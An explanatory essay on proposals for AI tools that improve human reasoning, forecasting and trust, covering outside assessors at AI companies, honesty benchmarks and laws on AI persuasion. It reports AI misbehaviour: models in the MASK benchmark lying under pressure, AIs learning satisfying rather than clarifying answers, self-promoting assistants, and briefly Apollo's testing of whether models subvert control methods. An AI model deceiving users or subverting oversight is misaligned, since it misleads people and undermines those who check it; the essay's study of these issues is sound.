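An accurate forecast doesn't help someone who can't follow the argument for it or won't believe it, so Finnveden also lists tools that would help people reason for themselves. One is an AI that can pass many ideological Turing tests, which means stating a view so well that people who hold it think the speaker does too. A user could then ask what a libertarian or a socialist would think of an argument, and get an answer that real libertarians or socialists would recognise as their own view.

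Other tools would check facts during a conversation, supply rough estimates where no statistics exist, or turn vague claims into falsifiable ones. An AI could also watch for common biases. If someone bases a guess on a high number they have just heard, the AI could offer a low one. If someone opposes raising a tax, the AI could ask whether they want to lower it and, if not, why they think the current rate is best.

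Finnveden also suggests giving an AI a lot of information about someone's views and having it look for contradictions, or for places where they demand stronger evidence from one side than the other. In a footnote, he passes on Fin Moorhouse's worry that consistency could make a mistaken worldview more extreme. Suppose someone believes that doctors are hiding a cure for cancer but trusts their own doctor. They can resolve the conflict by deciding that their own doctor is hiding the cure too. A tool that only detects conflicts can't determine which belief to drop. It would also need outside evidence, and the user would then have to trust it about facts, which is much more to ask than trusting it to find contradictions.

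Finnveden says that ideally someone would test whether such tools help people answer difficult questions. Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) ran one such test in *AI-Augmented Predictions*. They gave 991 people six forecasting questions and an AI assistant. One group's assistant followed the habits of superforecasters. The researchers told another group's assistant to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar things happen). A control group had a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts. Both stronger assistants improved accuracy by 24 to 28 percent over the control group.

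Oddly, the bad adviser helped about as much as the good one. When the researchers left out one question with an extreme outlier, the good adviser helped more, by 41 percent to 29. Even so, more of the benefit apparently came from having a capable model to talk to than from the reasoning habits it recommended. The experiment also doesn't show that people were better forecasters once they stopped using the assistant.

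In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a language model as a mediator for small groups in Britain discussing divisive political questions. Each person wrote down an opinion, the model drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, the members criticised the leading draft, and the model revised it. The project involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. This is encouraging for cooperation, but it is weaker evidence that AI can improve reasoning, because a group can agree on something false.

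Tom Davidson's proposal, *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation*, aims at truth more directly. As Finnveden summarises it, researchers would train AIs to manipulate people, study the techniques the AIs discover, and learn to detect them. The sign of a bad technique is that it works equally well whether the conclusion is true or false. A second AI could learn to recognise such techniques and point them out as someone reads or talks.

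The conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues come close to a first trial of Davidson's method. Demanding accuracy weakened the false case far more than the true one, and accuracy is the kind of difference the method should find. One drawback is that the research also produces a skilled manipulator, which its owners would have to keep from spreading. Research on how AI advice affects people's forecasts is also somewhat urgent, because past-casting doesn't work on people, so researchers have to ask them about future events and wait for the outcomes.

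### Won't companies build this anyway?

The LessWrong reader who asked what the market would supply on its own pointed out that AI companies' customers already value accuracy and hate made-up answers. Donors should therefore look for work that companies won't do better.

Finnveden answers this with two rules in his August essay. The first is to favor methods that improve with more computing power, because they tend to overtake methods that build in human expertise, a pattern AI researchers call the "bitter lesson". Having AIs write and mark thousands of forecasting questions fits this rule, since it gets better as computing gets cheaper. The second rule is to avoid work that industry already has huge incentives to do, such as making AI better at long tasks.

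Forecasting itself has since come much closer to failing the second rule. Startups such as FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen now build specialised forecasters, and xAI and Google DeepMind enter their systems in ForecastBench. Specialising helps, but the advantage is short-lived. Metaculus enters its own bots, which give a standard model a news summary and one plain prompt. One of them won the tournament in early 2025, but in spring 2026 none reached the top ten, where the bots had more elaborate designs. Yet Alexander puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialists. At that pace, a forecasting bot that a charity spent 2024 perfecting would have little advantage over them now.

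The benchmarks have lasted better, and so has the case for date-ordered training, which still lacks a large-scale trial. In 2026 Forethought was still asking for models with strict historical cutoffs, but it assumed investors were already interested in forecasting tools. Finnveden also argues that short-lived projects can be worthwhile if they train people who later improve newer models, or if they show governments early what AI can do. That may be true, but the same argument would justify almost any AI project.

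### What if nobody knows the answer?

The approaches described so far depend on finding out who was right, which nobody can do in much of philosophy. Finnveden is optimistic that researchers could find habits of reasoning that work on questions with known answers and then apply them elsewhere. He thinks that if Davidson's method taught an AI to spot bad arguments about history or economics, the AI's advice about arguments in ethics would be worth having too.

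Forethought is more worried about this step. It uses the term "epistemic misalignment" for tools that get better at something other than finding the truth, without anyone noticing. Suppose a company trains an AI to clarify concepts and rewards it whenever users find its answers helpful. Users can't easily tell whether an explanation is clarifying or just satisfying, so the AI may learn to give satisfying ones. Forethought says this could lead people, for example, to hand the universe to digital minds that aren't conscious, or to mistreat ones that are. All of this could happen even if the AI doesn't seek power.

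If a second AI judges the first, somebody still has to check the second. Small errors might shrink as the process repeats, or they might build up. Forethought says it has no clear picture of a solution, but it suggests working out what it would mean for a tool to be well calibrated on questions without clear answers, studying how current tools fail, and looking for kinds of training that there is some reason to think will lead towards the truth.

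Finnveden's optimism is at least partly testable. Researchers could develop a method on economics questions and then try it on history questions, where they know the answers but have not tuned the method. Success would show that good reasoning carries over between subjects, though not that it carries over to ethics. The closest result so far, from the test of conditional forecasts, is discouraging. AIs that were good at forecasting events were significantly worse at forecasting what would happen if a given condition held, and that is a much smaller change of subject than going from forecasting to philosophy.

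## How could people know which AI to trust, and should the law limit AI persuasion?

When people can't check an answer, they have to decide whether to trust its source. Finnveden describes two ways to make a model "transparently trustworthy" to people outside the company that built it. The model could justify each answer in enough detail for people to check the reasoning, or the company could show how it trained the model so that people could look for possible sources of bias.

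### Checking the reasoning or the training

Ideally, people could check each step of an AI's justification separately, and the conclusion would follow if every step held. The AI's motives would then hardly matter, just as a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. Finnveden concedes that this may be infeasible. One difficulty is that a policy argument, unlike a proof, can mislead by omission. An AI arguing for a dam could give correct figures for electricity and flood control, draw only valid inferences from them, and leave out the villages that the reservoir would flood. Someone who checked every line would find no mistake. A second AI assigned to argue against the dam might mention the villages, which is one reason to have AIs debate each other.

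A company can't easily show how it trained a model without revealing trade secrets. If training mostly teaches a model to imitate its data, outsiders need to know about the data, which is valuable and far too large for anyone to read. Finnveden thinks Constitutional AI, a method developed at Anthropic, makes some progress on this problem. The model produces much of its own training feedback by following a short list of written principles, which people can read even if they can't read the data. For text from the internet, a company could describe how it collected and filtered the pages.

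Outsiders may not believe what the company tells them. Finnveden proposes independent auditors, good whistleblower policies and, where the stakes are very high, technical ways to verify how a developer has used its computer chips. The methods that work will depend on who needs convincing. A busy voter will probably rely on a model's track record or on someone they trust, while a government with its own AI researchers could repeat key experiments or even a whole training run. Finnveden therefore suggests working out what auditors, opposition parties and foreign allies would each need to verify a company's claims, and urging them to get it.

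### What can outside assessors see?

Outside checking has improved a lot since Finnveden's post. In June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team still had to approve the text of the non-profit METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to METR (2026). By November, both OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to have outside assessors work inside their companies.

Anthropic's terms are more generous. The company announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and can use much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

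OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their access is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the methods used to control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal tests for deception and manipulation, with access that is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and can request redactions. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

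OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September. Critics told NPR that the programme falls far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). No assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't pre-approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) is glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors, but thinks the company appears to be backing away from Altman's pledge.

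An episode at Anthropic shows what this kind of access can achieve. In August, the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just under two and it considered a higher figure plausible. Only someone who had seen both versions could have noticed the difference. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

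But the public still couldn't check METR's own conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could disclose this and identify which findings depended on the missing evidence, but readers then have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement if METR is independent. Gyges disputes that it is in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and objecting that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but the objection about revocation still applies. Anthropic compares the assessors to bank examiners, who have legal authority.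 It plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such assessors, including how to fund them.

Nearly all this work concerns whether models are dangerous or hard to control, so people can learn little from it about whether a chatbot is honest about a tax bill or its own developer.

### Measuring whether an AI tells the truth

*Truthful AI*, the 2021 paper that Finnveden co-wrote, proposed a standard for such questions. AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system of its time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. This leaves room for honest mistakes that nobody could have caught. Institutions would test systems against the standard before and after release. Finnveden's January post asks people to develop the tests and a form of certification, and his August essay lists five things that independent evaluators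 could publish:

- the shares of an AI's statements that are clearly true, debatable and clearly false
- the results of lie-detection tests on the AI
- how far it contradicts itself in different contexts or with different audiences
- whether it becomes more evasive, changes its tone or switches sources when a question touches on politics or its developer's commercial interests
- whether people answer questions about a topic better or worse after discussing related topics with it

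**A contradiction test, with invented numbers.** An evaluator asks a campaign's chatbot whether a planning bill will lower house prices. In 100 conversations the user mentions being a renter, and in another 100 the user mentions owning a home. The chatbot answers "yes" to 80 of the renters and 10 of the owners. If *p* and *q* are the two shares of "yes" answers, a randomly chosen renter and owner get opposite answers with probability:

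*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

Some of this could just be inconsistency, since the chatbot also gives different renters different answers. Two renters get opposite answers with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, and two owners with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, for an average of 0.25. Subtracting that average leaves 0.49. The result always equals (*p* − *q*)², so a chatbot that answered at random would score about zero.

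This test is attractive because the evaluator doesn't need to know what the bill will do to house prices. For the same reason, a chatbot that tells everyone the same lie will pass. A chatbot that talks to renters about rents and to owners about parks will also pass, as long as it doesn't contradict itself. The measure of evasiveness and choice of sources might detect this kind of tailoring.

The most relevant test is whether people are better informed after using an AI, but a failure may be hard to detect. In the forecasting experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues, an assistant instructed to reason badly improved people's answers about as much as a good one did. An AI could also be useful on most questions but misleading on the one its owner cares about, so evaluators would have to test sensitive topics separately.

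Most of these measurements need only ordinary access to a chatbot, so an evaluator could start without waiting for a company to grant special access. Some kinds of lie detection, however, require access to the model's internals.

Researchers have already built tests like this. The MASK benchmark (Ren et al., 2025) measures honesty separately from accuracy. Testers first ask a model a question neutrally to establish what it believes, then put it in a situation that rewards a different answer, such as handling publicity for a company with a secret. The model counts as lying if it contradicts its earlier answer, but not if it is sincerely wrong. Leading models often lied under this pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so making models more capable won't necessarily solve the problem.

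Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The requests in each pair were for the same kind of help but took opposing political sides, and a Claude model judged whether the two responses were equally good. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic both wrote the test and used its own model as the judge, although it is slightly reassuring that two rivals scored higher. A high score also isn't evidence of truthfulness, because a model that argued equally well for both sides of a settled factual question would do very well.

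Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes a wider set of "epistemic virtue evals" with public leaderboards. "Flip tests" would change only which company or ideology a position belongs to and check whether the model's verdict changes. A similar test would change the user's apparent opinions to detect flattery. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim that a careful reader could reasonably take from an answer and check each against sources. A model would lose marks for a sentence that is true on one reading and false on another. Forethought hopes the rankings will reach journalists and give developers something to aim for, though it doesn't expect most people to look at them. It suggests varying the tests so that companies can't train their models to pass a fixed set.

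This is a reason for caution about one of OpenAI's principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole, because publishing it could help an attacker. But if a test finds that a model is untruthful, the company could correct the model's answers to the test questions without fixing the underlying tendency.

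### Who would people believe?

Most people won't read a benchmark, so Finnveden also proposes institutions that could earn their trust. One is a research organisation like GiveWell, whose work outsiders could spot-check. It could also train an AI to explain its findings, so that users could ask questions about the research without reading all of it.

Random spot checks are good at catching frequent careless errors but poor at catching a single deliberate lie. If 5 percent of the claims in a report are wrong, someone who checks 60 at random has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). If a report of 1,000 claims contains one lie, 60 random checks have only a 6 percent chance of finding it. Reviewers should therefore concentrate on the claims that the conclusion depends on most.

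Finnveden's other model is the Congressional Budget Office, which Congress set up in the 1970s to have its own non-partisan source of information. Until then, Congress had relied heavily on the Office of Management and Budget, whose director the president appoints. A similar agency for AI could advise on policy. The government would then depend less on companies' AI advisers, and the executive branch couldn't build a partisan adviser unchallenged. Alternatively, the government could require all its AI to be neutral and honest, with a non-partisan body to verify this.

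The United States has since adopted the requirement without the non-partisan body. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that requires agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. In December, the Office of Management and Budget, whose influence the Congressional Budget Office was meant to balance, issued guidance telling agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

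The order's defenders can point out that it governs only what the government buys, not what companies may sell to others. It also lets suppliers comply by disclosing things like a model's standing instructions and test results, which is close to what Finnveden wanted from companies. Critics can object that the order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its leading example of an ideological dogma and gives no example from the right, which signals to suppliers that the government is more worried about left-leaning errors than right-leaning ones.

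In the August essay, Finnveden had warned that a law against blatant falsehoods could be very bad if it became a tool for political agendas, though it could be good if people judged cases reasonably and set a high bar for "blatant". *Truthful AI* raised the same worry in 2021. Finnveden's best safeguard is to have many verifiers with different political affiliations. They could all inspect one project, or each train their own truth-seeking AI and see whether the answers converge. Agreement between a conservative and a progressive verifier would convince more people than a certificate from either alone, and it wouldn't depend on which party was in power.

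### Too little trust, or too much?

The largest recent survey of the kind Finnveden asked for suggests that people trust AI both too little and too much. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the consulting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for a 2025 report. Only 46 percent were willing to trust AI systems, yet 66 percent used AI regularly, and about two-thirds of those who used it at work had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. People's stated trust in AI is evidently a poor guide to how they use it, so a campaign to raise or lower trust in AI generally could make matters worse. Helping people tell which answers need checking would be more useful.

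Finnveden most wanted to know what would change people's minds, and the survey doesn't settle that. He suggests describing a future AI system to officials, AI researchers and voters from each party, then asking whether its training method, its test scores or a particular person's endorsement would persuade them to trust it. He warns against taking the answers too literally, because people struggle to predict how they would react to situations they have barely imagined, and their reactions will depend on what everyone else thinks.

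Habitual use makes Forethought's worry about "trust lock-in" plausible. People adopt tools they trust, and wide adoption makes a tool seem more trustworthy. Somebody with an agenda could exploit this by building an assistant that only looks neutral. Forethought thinks a mediocre tool that arrives early and, for commercial reasons, promotes itself and disparages its rivals is more likely. If people ask their assistant which assistant to use, they may never consider a better one. The danger is greatest for tools that judge what counts as misinformation, since a tool that people trust to settle disputes has enormous influence.

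Forethought nonetheless wants good tools in use early. Some tool will be first whatever happens, and it would be unfortunate if the people most worried about lock-in left that advantage to others. To protect against lock-in, they would build tools that outsiders can audit and keep a record that outsiders can inspect when people disagree about which tool to believe. Forethought also suggests that small organisations with good incentives evaluate the tools that richer companies build, because evaluating is cheaper than building. This seems the best opportunity for a charity, especially since it could run most truthfulness tests without a company's permission.

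### Should the law limit AI persuasion?

Finnveden's legal proposals are mostly about conversations with AI, which are harder to scrutinize than AI-made adverts. Journalists can examine a fake video and its victim can reply, because every viewer sees the same thing, but a chatbot can tell each voter something different in private. More than twenty US states have passed laws on deceptive AI-made images, video or audio in elections, but those laws do little about chatbots that argue in text.

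Finnveden proposes, among other things, that people should know when they are talking to an AI, and laws have gone further on this than on his other proposals. A California law in force since 2019 forbids using a bot to influence a vote or a sale while misleading people about its artificial identity. Another, in force since January 2026, requires companion chatbots to disclose that they are artificial if a reasonable person could mistake them for a human. The European Union's AI Act sets a broader duty, starting in August 2026, to tell people they are dealing with an AI unless this is obvious. These rules help keep people from mistaking an AI for a human, but they probably don't make AI much less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment, Gallegos and colleagues found that labelling policy messages as AI-generated did not reduce their effect on readers' opinions.

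Finnveden also suggests banning companies from paying to make another company's AI more favourable to them. Existing advertising law mostly requires companies to disclose that something is an advert, which is difficult to apply when an answer about running shoes only slightly favours one brand. When OpenAI announced adverts for ChatGPT in January 2026, it promised that they would not influence the answers. Flip tests could check such promises by swapping the advertiser's name with a competitor's and comparing the recommendations.

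Finnveden proposes requiring campaign chatbots either to cite sources for every claim or to take consistent positions with different users. Neither California's bot law nor the AI Act requires either. The Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, but only where they impair informed decisions and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Regulators would struggle to show that a misleading chat about pensions met that test.

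Finnveden hoped a citation rule would make campaign chatbots less engaging, but in the largest persuasion experiment, fact-heavy arguments were more persuasive. They were also less accurate, so a rule that let opponents check them could still be worthwhile. Someone would have to decide whether a source supported a claim, which would again create a risk of political control.

A consistency rule largely avoids this problem, because a regulator can show that a chatbot gave renters and owners opposite answers without deciding which answer was correct. But the rule would not stop a campaign from telling everyone the same falsehood.

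In the United States, any of these rules would also have to satisfy the First Amendment. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) that false statements don't lose First Amendment protection merely by being false, and in 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election material. Courts have been more willing to uphold disclosure rules, and in *Citizens United* (2010) the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political adverts say who is behind them. A duty to identify a chatbot and its sponsor therefore has the best chance of surviving, though it probably does the least to limit persuasion. A consistency rule is more open to challenge, because human canvassers may legally tell different voters different things. Its defenders could reply that a campaign can't have thousands of canvassers give contradictory answers without some of them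 revealing it, but can easily have a chatbot do so.

Enforcement is also difficult, because private chats leave no public record and anyone can run an open model on their own computer. Finnveden's proposal avoids part of this problem because it covers only live AI content that campaigns and political action committees pay for, and those organisations already have to report their spending. Officials could pose as voters and run the contradiction test themselves. They would miss foreign operations and volunteers acting alone, who would probably ignore the rule anyway.

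Before anyone passes such a law, Finnveden would like researchers to test how much a restriction hampers a chatbot that argues for falsehoods, compared with an honest one. Costello and colleagues came close to this in their conspiracy experiments, where telling the model to be accurate mainly hampered it when it argued for the false side. But the researchers wanted their model to obey the instruction, while a campaign would have good reason to look for ways around it.
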